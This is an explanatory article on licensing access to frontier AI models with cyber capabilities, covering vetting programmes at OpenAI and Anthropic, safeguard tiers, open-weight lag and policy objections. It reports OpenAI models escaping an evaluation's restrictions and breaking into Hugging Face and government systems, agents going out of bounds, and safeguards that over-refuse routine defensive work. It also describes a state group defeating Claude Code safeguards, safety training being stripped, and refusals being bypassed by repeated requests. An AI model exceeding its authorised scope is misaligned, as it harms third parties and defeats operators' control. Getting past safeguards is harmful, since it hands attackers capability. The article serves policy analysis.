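# Licensing access to frontier AI models, and binding the staff and contractors of licence holders

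## What an access licence is and whom it binds

An access licence is permission to use an AI model, or some capability of a model, that other people may not use. The company that built the model, a government or a professional body can grant one. In 2026 discussion of these licences has mostly concerned frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time, and above all their skill at computer security. That skill is dual-use, because a model that finds a flaw in a hospital's network for the people who will repair it can find the same flaw for someone who wants to break in. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, now reserve their strongest security models for customers they have vetted. Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), called this "selective access" and observed that it gives the two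 companies a say in which defenders get the best tools.

In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) discusses the English Ale Houses Act of 1552, which required alehouse keepers to hold a licence in order to curb disorder among drinkers. The Act shut out unlicensed publicans and made licensed ones responsible for the behaviour of their customers, who needed no licence themselves. An access licence for an AI model has much the same structure. One company applies for the licence, and people the developer may never have heard of then work under it.

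### Four kinds of licence

Writers on AI use "licence" for at least four different permissions, and an argument against one may not apply to the others.

A developer licence, the tool debated in 2023, is permission to train or release a model. In May of that year Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged a Senate subcommittee to set up an agency to license developers of the most capable systems, with the power to enforce safety standards and revoke licences. A week later Microsoft endorsed the idea in a policy blueprint, *Governing AI*, which proposed licences for training and deploying the most capable models and further licences for the data centres that run them. Microsoft would have identified "highly capable" models at first by the computing power used to train them, which is easy to measure, and later by tests of what they can do.

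Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, showed how such a regime might work by applying it to Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to release it to customers. Smith wanted rules for the early stages because a model can do harm before its release. For example, if the data centre has poor security, a rival state could steal the model as soon as training ends.

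The former FCC chairman objected to the plan on two grounds. His agency oversaw more than three million licences for the use of radio frequencies, and in his experience they came to protect the businesses that held them more than the public. He also thought that a licence that applied only to the largest developers would leave a great deal of AI uncovered, because anyone can download smaller open models for free, much as pirate radio stations operate without a broadcast licence. Both objections concern licences to make models, but they also apply to licences to use them. In that case, the protected businesses would be the approved customers, and refused applicants would turn to whatever open model is good enough for their purpose.

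The proposals of 2023 gave access licences only a small place. Microsoft borrowed the "know your customer" principle from banking, where banks verify their customers' identities, assess the risk they pose and monitor their transactions. It suggested that, for sensitive uses, a data centre's operator should know who was using the model, but it left open who should collect that information. In the access programmes of 2026, developers do much of this checking themselves. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks and the intended use, and warns that no contract or purchase guarantees access to its specialised security model. An access licence therefore differs from an ordinary software licence, which is usually available to anyone willing to pay and accept the terms.

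An export licence is a government's permission to send controlled goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Some governments also require one before a company shares controlled knowledge with a foreigner inside the country. The decision depends on both the destination and the recipient, so a reputable recipient may still be refused because of the country it is in. Nationality became an issue in the AI debate in June 2026, when Anthropic took two new models offline to comply with a presidential directive blocking their use by foreign nationals, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

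An occupational licence is permission to practise a trade, such as law or medicine. It belongs to a person, who takes it from one employer to the next and can lose it for misconduct. OpenAI accepts applications from individuals as well as organisations, but approval gives them access only to OpenAI's models. It does not affect whether a person may work as a security tester.

### How one model can serve users differently

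Access licences depend on the fact that most people use frontier models remotely. The model stays on computers that the developer or a cloud company runs, and a customer's software sends it requests and receives answers over the internet through an application programming interface (API). Because every request passes through machines under the developer's control, the developer can apply different rules to different accounts. It has no such control over a model that it publishes in full. Smith gives the example of Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download and modify.

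The rules take the form of safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer places on a model. Many of the filters are classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse and can stop the main model from responding. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, was for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. When the classifiers flagged a request to Fable 5 as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answered instead, and the user was told of the switch. Anthropic said this happened in under 5 per cent of sessions.

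A developer can also lift safeguards for one subject and keep them for another. Anthropic planned a separate programme for biologists, who would get the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards in place. An access licence can therefore be so narrow that a virologist and a penetration tester (someone who attacks a system with its owner's consent to find weak points) could hold licences for the same model and be unable to use it for each other's work.

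Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 5.5 with three safeguard settings, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Under each, the model had five attempts at each of ten multi-stage cyber challenges. With the settings for ordinary customers, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the settings for approved defenders, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. With the settings for approved "red teams", who simulate attacks, the filters blocked nothing and the model completed 34 of the 50.

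These are the developer's own figures, from a test built around the sort of work that a defender's licence is not meant to cover, so the four successes do not measure how useful that licence is for defence. The figures do show that nearly all of the variation came from the settings. Only the 16 failures at the red-team level reflect the model's own limits.

This arrangement also burdens ordinary customers. Anthropic concedes in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its general models block most cyber work, and that it is still trying to reduce the number of harmless coding requests they block.

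In August 2026 OpenAI divided its programme, Daybreak, into two levels. Blue offers general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, while Red offers models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security research. The newest Red model, GPT-6 Cyber, is a version of the general model GPT-6 Astra, as IBTimes Australia reported in *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

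The choice of method affects what happens when classifiers fail. If licensed and unlicensed users share one model, an unlicensed user who gets past the classifiers has roughly the same access as a licence holder. If the licence covers a separately trained model, that user reaches only the general model, although that may be dangerous enough. Such a failure is a real possibility. Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal method of defeating its safeguards, but also that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test.

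Some safeguards remain in place for licence holders. OpenAI's models refuse some requests even from approved users, and Anthropic's red-team level still blocks requests to deploy ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files to extort payment.

### The people who work under one licence

An invented firm illustrates who is involved. It tests other organisations' computer security and has 40 employees: 12 testers, 3 managers and 25 support staff. Two freelancers work for it on some jobs, and it subcontracts part of its work to a company abroad. After a data breach at a hospital, the hospital's lawyers hired the firm to find out how the intruders got in and whether anyone else could do the same. The firm wants to use a restricted model for the job.

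The developer grants access and sets the safeguards. The licence holder is the person or organisation that receives access and answers for its use, in this case the firm. The firm's employees are unlicensed staff, meaning they work under the firm's permission and hold none of their own. This applies to the bookkeeper and to all 12 testers, however well qualified the testers are.

OpenAI restricts access to approved internal users working on authorised security tasks, and tells organisations to keep a separate workspace for them. The firm therefore should not give all 40 employees a login, and twelve accounts might be enough. Some of the other 28 will still have contact with the work, such as the administrator who creates the accounts or whoever proofreads the final report on the hospital's weaknesses.

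The freelancers, independent contractors whom the firm engages for particular jobs, are harder to classify. OpenAI forbids customers to extend access to "external users", but its overview of the programme does not define the term, and a freelancer who spends three months on the firm's projects could plausibly count as external or not. Freelancers could not always solve this by applying in their own names, because Anthropic's red-team level is open to security-testing firms but currently closed to individual researchers. At that level, they would have to work through a firm or go without access.

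To the hospital, the company abroad is a subcontractor, because the hospital's contract is with the testing firm. The testing firm did not choose the company's employees and cannot dismiss them, and the company may hire subcontractors of its own. The usual way to bind these people is a flow-down clause, a contract term that obliges a contractor to accept the licence holder's duties and to impose them on anyone it hires. The clause cannot create a right of access that the developer has withheld. OpenAI prohibits resale, "proxying" and downstream access for third parties, and lending a login to a foreign company looks very much like one of these.

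The hospital and its lawyers are clients, and the firm may not give them a login. OpenAI allows approved customers to test only systems that they own or have explicit authorisation to test, so the firm needs permission to use the model from the developer and permission to test the network from whoever has the right to grant it. Although the lawyers signed the contract, the network belongs to the hospital, so a careful firm would get the hospital's written consent before it began.

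The last link is software in the form of an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a task of many steps with little supervision, normally under a person's credentials. OpenAI allows approved customers to build its models into automated security tools, so a tester at the firm might start an agent in the evening and read its findings the next morning. If the agent goes beyond the hospital's network into a supplier's, it does so from the tester's account.

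OpenAI evidently regards this as a practical risk. IBTimes Australia reports that for GPT-6 Cyber the company checks whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation and, by default, accepts automated requests only from approved networks. In OpenAI's own tests, without the safety instructions it adds in deployment, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07 per cent of graded runs, against 5.51 per cent for its predecessor. The lower rate would still mean seven incidents in 10,000 runs if it held outside the laboratory. Under an access licence, the licence holder is the first to answer for those incidents, since an agent cannot sign an undertaking or lose its job.

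### Confidentiality, privilege and disciplinary authority

Confidentiality is a duty not to disclose information, and a law or a court can usually override it. The testing firm will owe this duty to the hospital, since its testers may see patients' records and will learn where the network is weak. Using a restricted model complicates the duty, because whatever a tester types into a prompt goes to the developer's systems.

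Legal privilege, a right to withhold certain communications or documents even from a court or regulator, is stronger than confidentiality but covers less. If a patient sues the hospital and the court orders it to produce the testing firm's findings, confidentiality alone will probably not protect them, but privilege might. This is one reason lawyers, rather than the hospital's computing department, might hire a testing firm after a breach. Their involvement does not make every document privileged, since that depends on local law and how they have arranged the work.

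Disciplinary authority is the power to investigate, suspend, fine or bar a person or firm for breach of licence duties. In the example, no single party holds all of it. The developer can close the testing firm's account, which would punish 12 testers for the conduct of one. The firm can dismiss the tester responsible, but it cannot stop a competitor with its own access licence from hiring that tester the following week. The firm can also end its contract with the company abroad, but the developer has no contract with any of that company's employees.

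## Whether access should be restricted to licence holders

The argument for restricting a model to licence holders has three premises. A capability such as finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Defenders need time, because repairing a flaw everywhere takes longer than finding it. Letting vetted defenders use the model before anyone else gives them that time. If the premises are true, they justify a delay but not a permanent restriction, because they give no reason to keep the model restricted once defenders have had that time.

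### The case for a head start

Attackers use frontier models when they can get them. In November 2025 Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had defeated the safeguards on Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and used it against roughly thirty targets around the world. According to Just Security, the group automated 80 to 90 per cent of the operation.

Newer models can carry out harder cyberattacks without human help. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built with strong protections and no deliberate way in. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems but gave them no advice on how to do it. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while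 the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, a price that would deter few criminals.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards and some of Windows' own protections, there was no security team to respond, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

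The same skill is valuable in defence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that penetration testers could judge an adversary's capabilities more accurately if they had the same tools. If the hypothetical testing firm examines the hospital's network with a weaker model than the intruders have, it may report that the network is secure when the stronger model would get in.

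Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue in *Beyond Glasswing* that AI has so far sped up the discovery of software flaws much more than their repair. The title refers to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A software maker must test each patch for conflicts, and then its customers must test it again while keeping their own systems running. A careless patch can do serious damage, as when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports in 2024.

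This account of why defenders need time is plausible, but Ee and Kraprayoon give no figures for how quickly organisations patch. The gap may also narrow. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts that AI will help software makers build and test fixes, and that defenders will eventually gain a decisive advantage because they control their own networks and, if they invest enough, can monitor everything that happens on them. The case for a head start is therefore strongest for the years before defenders have made that investment.

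Ee and Kraprayoon coined the term "differential access", which *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) defines as shaping access to AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage. The paper sets out three approaches. For low-risk capabilities, a developer promotes access, for example by publishing the model or subsidising its use. For riskier ones, it manages access by checking identities and giving priority to defenders whose work protects others. For the most dangerous, it denies access by default and admits only a select few. The developer chooses an approach by assessing what the model can do, which defenders matter most and whether they could use it safely.

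Under managed access, the testing firm would have a good claim to access because it protects several clients. The hospital's own claim would be weaker if it had few security staff, even though an attack on it could kill people. *Asymmetry by Design* partly addresses this with a sample scheme in which the model's operator, perhaps a government, keeps tight control of the model and uses it to test other organisations' defences as a service. The hospital would get the findings without needing its own access to the model.

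Differential access includes a duty to help defenders as well as a reason to refuse others. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that denying a capability to all defenders creates an "offensive overhang", in which organisations grow more vulnerable to adversaries who have obtained a similar capability elsewhere. Ee and Kraprayoon think that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete strategy for helping the neediest organisations use access to improve their security. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, want the US government to take the lead because they consider the companies' programmes too limited in scope.

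### A model with three tiers

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) extends the idea from computer security to AI in general. It sorts AI systems into three tiers, with stricter conditions of access at each. The conditions also cover a model's weights, the numerical parameters a person needs to run and modify it independently.

| Tier | Purpose | Who may use it | Weights |
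|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning | Education and training | Anyone, including anonymous users | Open |
| 2. Exploration | Research and development | Identified users, under conditions that tighten as capability rises | Open or gated |
| 3. Frontier | Work of the highest capability and consequence | Vetted organisations, for vetted purposes, with full records of use | Not publicly downloadable |

A system's tier depends on its capability (*C*), its autonomy (*A*), the consequences of failure in the field where it works (*D*), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (*S*). Each of these points to a tier, and the system goes into the highest:

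*T* = max{*T*<sub>C</sub>(*C*), *T*<sub>A</sub>(*A*), *T*<sub>D</sub>(*D*), *T*<sub>S</sub>(*S*)}

For example, a moderately capable agent that runs overnight with authority to act on outside systems could be placed in Tier 3 because of its autonomy alone, and its developer could not lower it to Tier 1 by calling it a teaching tool.

Toh and Jain then measure the breadth of access, *X*, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone may download the system anonymously), and set an upper limit on it, *B*. The limit falls as capability, autonomy or consequence rises, and rises with demonstrated safety. It reaches zero at a maximum capability beyond which they think nobody should build or deploy a system at all. They also express the limit in terms of risk:

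*B* = max{*X* : *R*(*C*, *A*, *D*, *K*(*X*, *S*)) ≤ *R*<sub>max</sub>}

Here *R* is the expected risk, *R*<sub>max</sub> is the most risk a regulator will tolerate, and *K* is the strength of the controls, which weaken as access widens. The formula gives the widest access at which the risk stays tolerable.

The formula has no estimated values, and Toh and Jain describe their curves as illustrative. It also leaves out what defenders gain from access. If more hospitals could use a capable model to repair their networks, wider access might reduce the total risk. The right breadth of access could then increase with capability over some range, which would break the rule that more capability always means less access. *Asymmetry by Design* also proposes restricting access as capability grows, but it weighs the defensive benefit in each case.

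Tier 3 is also broad, covering any system "at or near the frontier". Read literally, that would include Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the general public with filters. The argument for a head start in computer security does not support vetting everyone who wants a frontier model's help with everyday tasks such as editing a spreadsheet.

Toh and Jain prefer that independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, assign the tiers. Developers would be fast, but nobody would check their work, while statutory thresholds are authoritative but slow and coarse. Toh and Jain accept that their scheme would concentrate capability in fewer hands, that weights leak, and that some developers in other countries will publish weights regardless. They expect the scheme to make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive, but not to end it.

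### How long the head start lasts

Restricting access to a model loses most of its effect once anyone can download an equally capable one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated how long that takes by testing two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

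AISI also set them a longer test called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI estimated an overall lag of 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

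Other estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for a newer model, GLM-5.3. For general capability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla report from September that put the lag at just over four months. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments expect China to have comparable cyber models in slightly less than a year, if it does not already have them.

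The average lag between closed and open models can hide large differences between skills. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) worked with AISI to assess Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to release its weights in July 2026. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, so an attacker who could keep trying would already have a model able to break into a small, weakly defended network. Four publicly released closed models had completed it earlier. When the task was to exploit flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, the most capable models gained the ability to run any program in an average of 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none. In the summer of 2026, restricting the best closed models therefore still kept this skill from people who had only open ones.

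How long this will last is uncertain. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so with a lag of 4 to 7 months, an open-weight equivalent would appear between January and April 2027. But AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

A particular defender's lead is also shorter than the lag. If the testing firm waits six weeks for approval and the hospital then needs three months to install the repairs, a four-month lead will run out before the repairs are finished.

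A developer cannot recall published weights, and removing the safeguards is cheap. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals without undoing its safety training, by repeating each request until the model complied. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with the closed models AISI compared.

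Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The Hugging Face case is good evidence that open models help a company with AI expertise, but weak evidence that they would help a hospital that lacks it.

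### Harm from an operator that is already trusted

In July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI models got around the restrictions of an internal evaluation and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face and others controlled by the Australian and Canadian governments. Vetting customers for access licences would not have prevented this break-in, because the developer itself was operating the models. Vetting checks a user's honesty and competence, and in this case the models went beyond what their operator had authorised.

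A supporter of restriction can fairly reply that a rule against hostile users need not also prevent accidents. But the accident does affect how a licence should work, because each licence creates another place where a model runs with fewer safeguards, and a testing firm of 40 people has far fewer resources than OpenAI for containing an agent that leaves its assigned network. A licence therefore needs conditions on where agents may run and who can stop them, as well as on the user's identity and purpose.

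For the developers themselves, outside inspection is a more direct remedy, though it has been limited so far. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes the investigation after the Hugging Face break-in. Two staff from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from another organisation spent six days in total at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

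In November 2026 OpenAI announced assessments by four outside groups. One of them, Apollo Research, will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo's assessors may speak to. Mother Jones, which reported these terms, is critical of OpenAI, and its parent company has sued OpenAI, but therep­orted terms come from Apollo's own announcement.

### Who gains and who is left out

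A restricted release lets the developer, and any government that can direct it, decide whose computers become safer first. Arun reports in an opinion piece that the first 40 organisations with access to Mythos Preview were all American except AISI. According to R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New*, Anthropic later widened access to 200, then paused the rollout because of the June directive on foreign nationals.

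Indian writers disagree about how their country should respond. Pradhan (2026), in *The Making of a Mythos*, sees an asymmetry in access and calls on India to update or replace the old systems in its critical infrastructure. Chaudhuri (2026), in *Securing Access to Frontier AI*, argues for a "trusted corridor" between India and the United States. Prakash (2026), in *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*, rejects dependence on American proprietary models as a supply-chain risk and recommends open-source resources.

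The events of June support this point, which Prakash made in April. An Indian bank that had built its defences on Anthropic's newest models would have lost access to them within days of their release because of a decision in Washington. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a wider pattern, in which the US government has used economic pressure to show its control over frontier AI while saying little about regulation.

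Small firms and independent researchers are also at a disadvantage. *Asymmetry by Design* gives an example in which managed access would exclude small businesses and the general public because they are less critical and less able to use the model securely. But a small firm may be the only company that tests a rural hospital's security. Ee and Kraprayoon, who support managed access, concede that it sharply divides haves from have-nots and makes developers' claims difficult to verify, because outsiders cannot test the model.

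The developers also have a commercial interest. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many in the industry sincerely hold their views on safety, but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper open-weight rivals. This is a reason to check claims of danger independently, but it does not show that the claims are false, and AISI's tests give some support for them.

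People without access to the model can still benefit from its use. Apple and the Linux Foundation, which supports the development of the Linux operating system, were among the partners in Project Glasswing. When they fix a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installs the update benefits, in any country. But these fixes don't help a hospital whose weakness is a badly configured server or an old machine that no longer receives updates.

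Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) proposes standards for the effects of AI that would apply to everyone, licensed or not. It compares them to the FCC's technical standards, which a talking toy had to meet because it gave off a weak radio signal. Such standards would avoid creating a privileged group of users, but they would do less than restricted access to stop criminals, who already break the law when they attack a hospital. Restricting access would hinder criminals only by making a capable model harder to get.

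### Kapoor and Narayanan's objections

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, have written two essays against restriction. The earlier one, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, is about developer licences. They argue that malicious developers would train models without a licence, and that governments could catch them only by monitoring data centres more and more closely as training gets cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. They estimated that a model as capable as Falcon, one of the best open language models of the time, would cost less than $1 million to train.

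These objections apply only to developer licences, since a developer can refuse a customer without monitoring anyone's data centre. The warning about "monoculture" also applies mostly to developer licences. The warning is that if only a few companies are allowed to build models, thousands of applications will share the same security flaws, and employers who use the same hiring software might all reject the same candidate. An access licence doesn't change the number of models, but defenders who all rely on one restricted model might overlook the same weaknesses.

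Their objection about regulatory capture, in which businesses bend the rules to their own advantage, applies to both kinds of licence. The former FCC chairman's similar complaint about radio licences also applies to both.

The later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, is about government limits on what AI companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan say that an intervention needs stronger justification if it acts on harms that have not yet happened, if it restricts people who are not responsible for them, or if it bypasses normal lawmaking. A developer's own programme has the first two features to some degree. A presidential directive can have all three, and it also raises constitutional questions.

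Kapoor and Narayanan mainly object that restriction depends on a single chokepoint. Open models follow within months, so a government determined to keep a capability scarce would have to restrict those models too, and then perhaps research and the movement of researchers. They recall that the US government once tried to control the export of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later reversed the policy, and encryption became the basis of online commerce.

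They would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from attacks. This includes rewards for people who report flaws, better patching, and AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals and power grids. They point out that automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools were free to everyone, including attackers, and became a standard part of defence.

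The comparison with older tools is useful but incomplete, because a person still had to work out how to exploit the flaws those tools found and how to move through a network. In the Zero Energy test, the models found flaws, exploited them and moved through the network themselves. AISI said it had not seen this behaviour in any of its earlier simulated networks.

The objection about escalating controls depends on how long the restriction is meant to last. Toh and Jain want lasting controls on frontier systems and, as Kapoor and Narayanan would predict, oppose publishing frontier weights. A temporary head start does not require a ban on publishing weights, because its supporters already expect open models to catch up.

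Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and Ee and Kraprayoon accept that the time gained is useless without patching. They disagree about whether restriction makes patching more likely. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restriction may divert money and political attention from patching, while Ee and Kraprayoon think it provides time to do it. Kapoor and Narayanan explain why the US government may waste that time: resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, while the executive can restrict a company on its own.

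### Evidence from occupational licensing

Research on occupational licensing offers a rough guide to the costs of an approved list. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023), Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas compared states that license an occupation with states that do not. They estimated that licensing raised wages by about 15 per cent and hours per worker by 3 per cent, and reduced employment by 29 per cent. Customers valued licensed work more highly, but not by enough to offset the costs. The net loss averaged 12 per cent of the total value that workers and consumers derived from the occupation, and workers bore about 70 per cent of that loss.

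In *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes? The Case of Dentistry* (2000), Kleiner and Robert Kudrle used the dental health of new US Air Force recruits to compare the quality of care in states with stricter and looser rules for licensing dentists. Stricter rules raised prices and dentists' earnings but did not improve the recruits' teeth. Because every state licensed its dentists, the study shows only the effect of making a licence harder to get, not what would happen without licensing.

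The direction of these results is more likely to apply to access licences than their size. The effect on employment should be smaller, because a security tester without an access licence can still work with other tools, while an unlicensed dentist may not practise. The exception would be if hospitals and insurers began to require testers to use the restricted model. An access licence would then work much like an occupational licence, and the 12 testers at the invented firm could charge more because their competitors had failed to get one.

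The evidence on quality is harder to apply. A dentist's licence is meant to protect the dentist's patients, whereas an access licence is meant to protect strangers whom a malicious user might attack, and neither study measured that kind of harm. A restriction that did not improve security testers' work could still be worthwhile if it delayed a wave of ransomware attacks. Its supporters would need separate evidence of that benefit, while the evidence on prices and entry gives them reason to expect drawbacks.

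### When restriction is worth its cost

Restricting access makes sense only for a capability that attackers cannot already get. Regulators should compare a model with whichever open-weight model is best at the particular skill, since a general ranking can mislead. By that standard, the results of July 2026 gave little reason to withhold a model merely because it could sometimes complete The Last Ones, but more reason to withhold one that could reliably take control of a computer through its browser.

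Defenders must also be able to finish repairs before their lead runs out. This is most realistic for shared software, where a few maintainers can prepare a fix for millions of users. Organisations with old equipment and few specialists are the least likely to finish in time, unless someone pays for help. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest sending engineers to work inside such organisations, and cite UPGRADE, a US government programme that is investing more than $40 million in tools to find and patch flaws in hospital systems. Without such spending, a hospital may be no safer when the restriction ends than when it began.

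Restricting access does less harm if excluded organisations can get protection another way, such as through the testing service that *Asymmetry by Design* describes. It does more harm if approval depends on nationality or commercial ties, because attackers can enter through a supplier or foreign branch that had no access.

The restriction should also end on a set date or when a set condition is met. When the Trump administration limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers it had approved, OpenAI called the arrangement temporary and said such a process should not become "the long-term default", as O'Brien reported. A sensible condition would be the release of an open-weight model with the same skill. After that, the restriction would still burden the testing firm and its clients but would no longer keep the skill from attackers.

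## How developers vet applicants and set levels of access

A developer that restricts a model needs a way to tell defenders from attackers, and the two may describe their work in the same terms. OpenAI and Anthropic have each built an application process with levels of access, and each level has safeguards matched to the applicant's work. At both companies, the lowest level is for people who investigate attacks and repair flaws, and a higher level permits simulated attacks. Anthropic publishes a detailed list of the evidence it wants for its higher levels, while OpenAI describes its criteria in general terms.

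### OpenAI's levels

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, and by June it had three levels of access. Anyone could use the general model, GPT-5.5, with ordinary safeguards. Approved defenders could use the same model with looser safeguards, and OpenAI thought this level was enough for the great majority of defensive work. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for penetration testing and for writing exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a flaw.

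The ordinary safeguards interfered with some routine work. In an example OpenAI published, a user asked GPT-5.5 to write a demonstration exploit for a flaw in a web-programming tool. Running such an exploit is a common way to check that a repair has worked, and the flaw had been public since December 2025. OpenAI's system flagged the chat as a possible security risk and suggested that the user apply to the programme. Many defenders had similar trouble with other companies' models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

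On 10 August OpenAI reorganised the programme into Daybreak Blue, for general models, and Daybreak Red, for specialised ones. GPT-6 Astra complicated this division. Axios reported that OpenAI had delayed Astra because it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, and after the release in September OpenAI kept its cyber functions under closer control than those of earlier general models. On 21 November OpenAI still gave Blue customers Astra with ordinary safeguards only. By 30 November OpenAI had made an exception for Blue users whose organisation also held Red approval. The levels then worked as follows:

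| Model | No approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards, unless the organisation also holds Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
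| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Most Blue customers must therefore choose between a newer model that refuses more and an older one that refuses less. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers say Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Their complaint will be stronger if Blue still excludes Astra's cyber functions when an open-weight equivalent appears.

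OpenAI counts "thousands" of security professionals in Daybreak but gives no breakdown by level.

### What OpenAI asks of applicants

Individuals can apply only for Blue. In August OpenAI offered both levels to approved individuals and organisations, but by November only organisations could apply for Red. A few individuals had Red access as exceptions.

An individual applicant must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. OpenAI then requires the following steps:

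1. The applicant turns on Advanced Account Security, a setting that disables passwords and codes sent by text message, and registers at least two other ways to sign in. One must be a physical security key, a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy from it.
2. The applicant saves a set of recovery keys and signs in again.
3. The applicant verifies their identity.
4. The applicant chooses which physical key to use for Daybreak.
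5. OpenAI reviews the application, and may refuse it even if every earlier step succeeded.

The identity check establishes who opened the account, and the physical key makes it harder for anyone else to take it over. A criminal who cannot pass the check may find it easier to steal a login from someone who has.

An administrator applies on behalf of an organisation. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security capabilities, the defensive work it plans and the workspace it will use. OpenAI also considers the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider field of cybersecurity, so two equally honest applicants could get different answers. After approval, the setting that reduces the model's refusals stays off until an administrator turns it on for particular people or projects.

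OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and it tells rejected applicants very little about why they failed. Its support staff are not allowed to override a decision or give details of the checks behind it. An explanation could help a malicious applicant prepare a better application, but an honest applicant can't correct an error without knowing what it was. Errors do happen. OpenAI found a technical fault in its own verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and apologised. It told the account holders to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of getting their access back.

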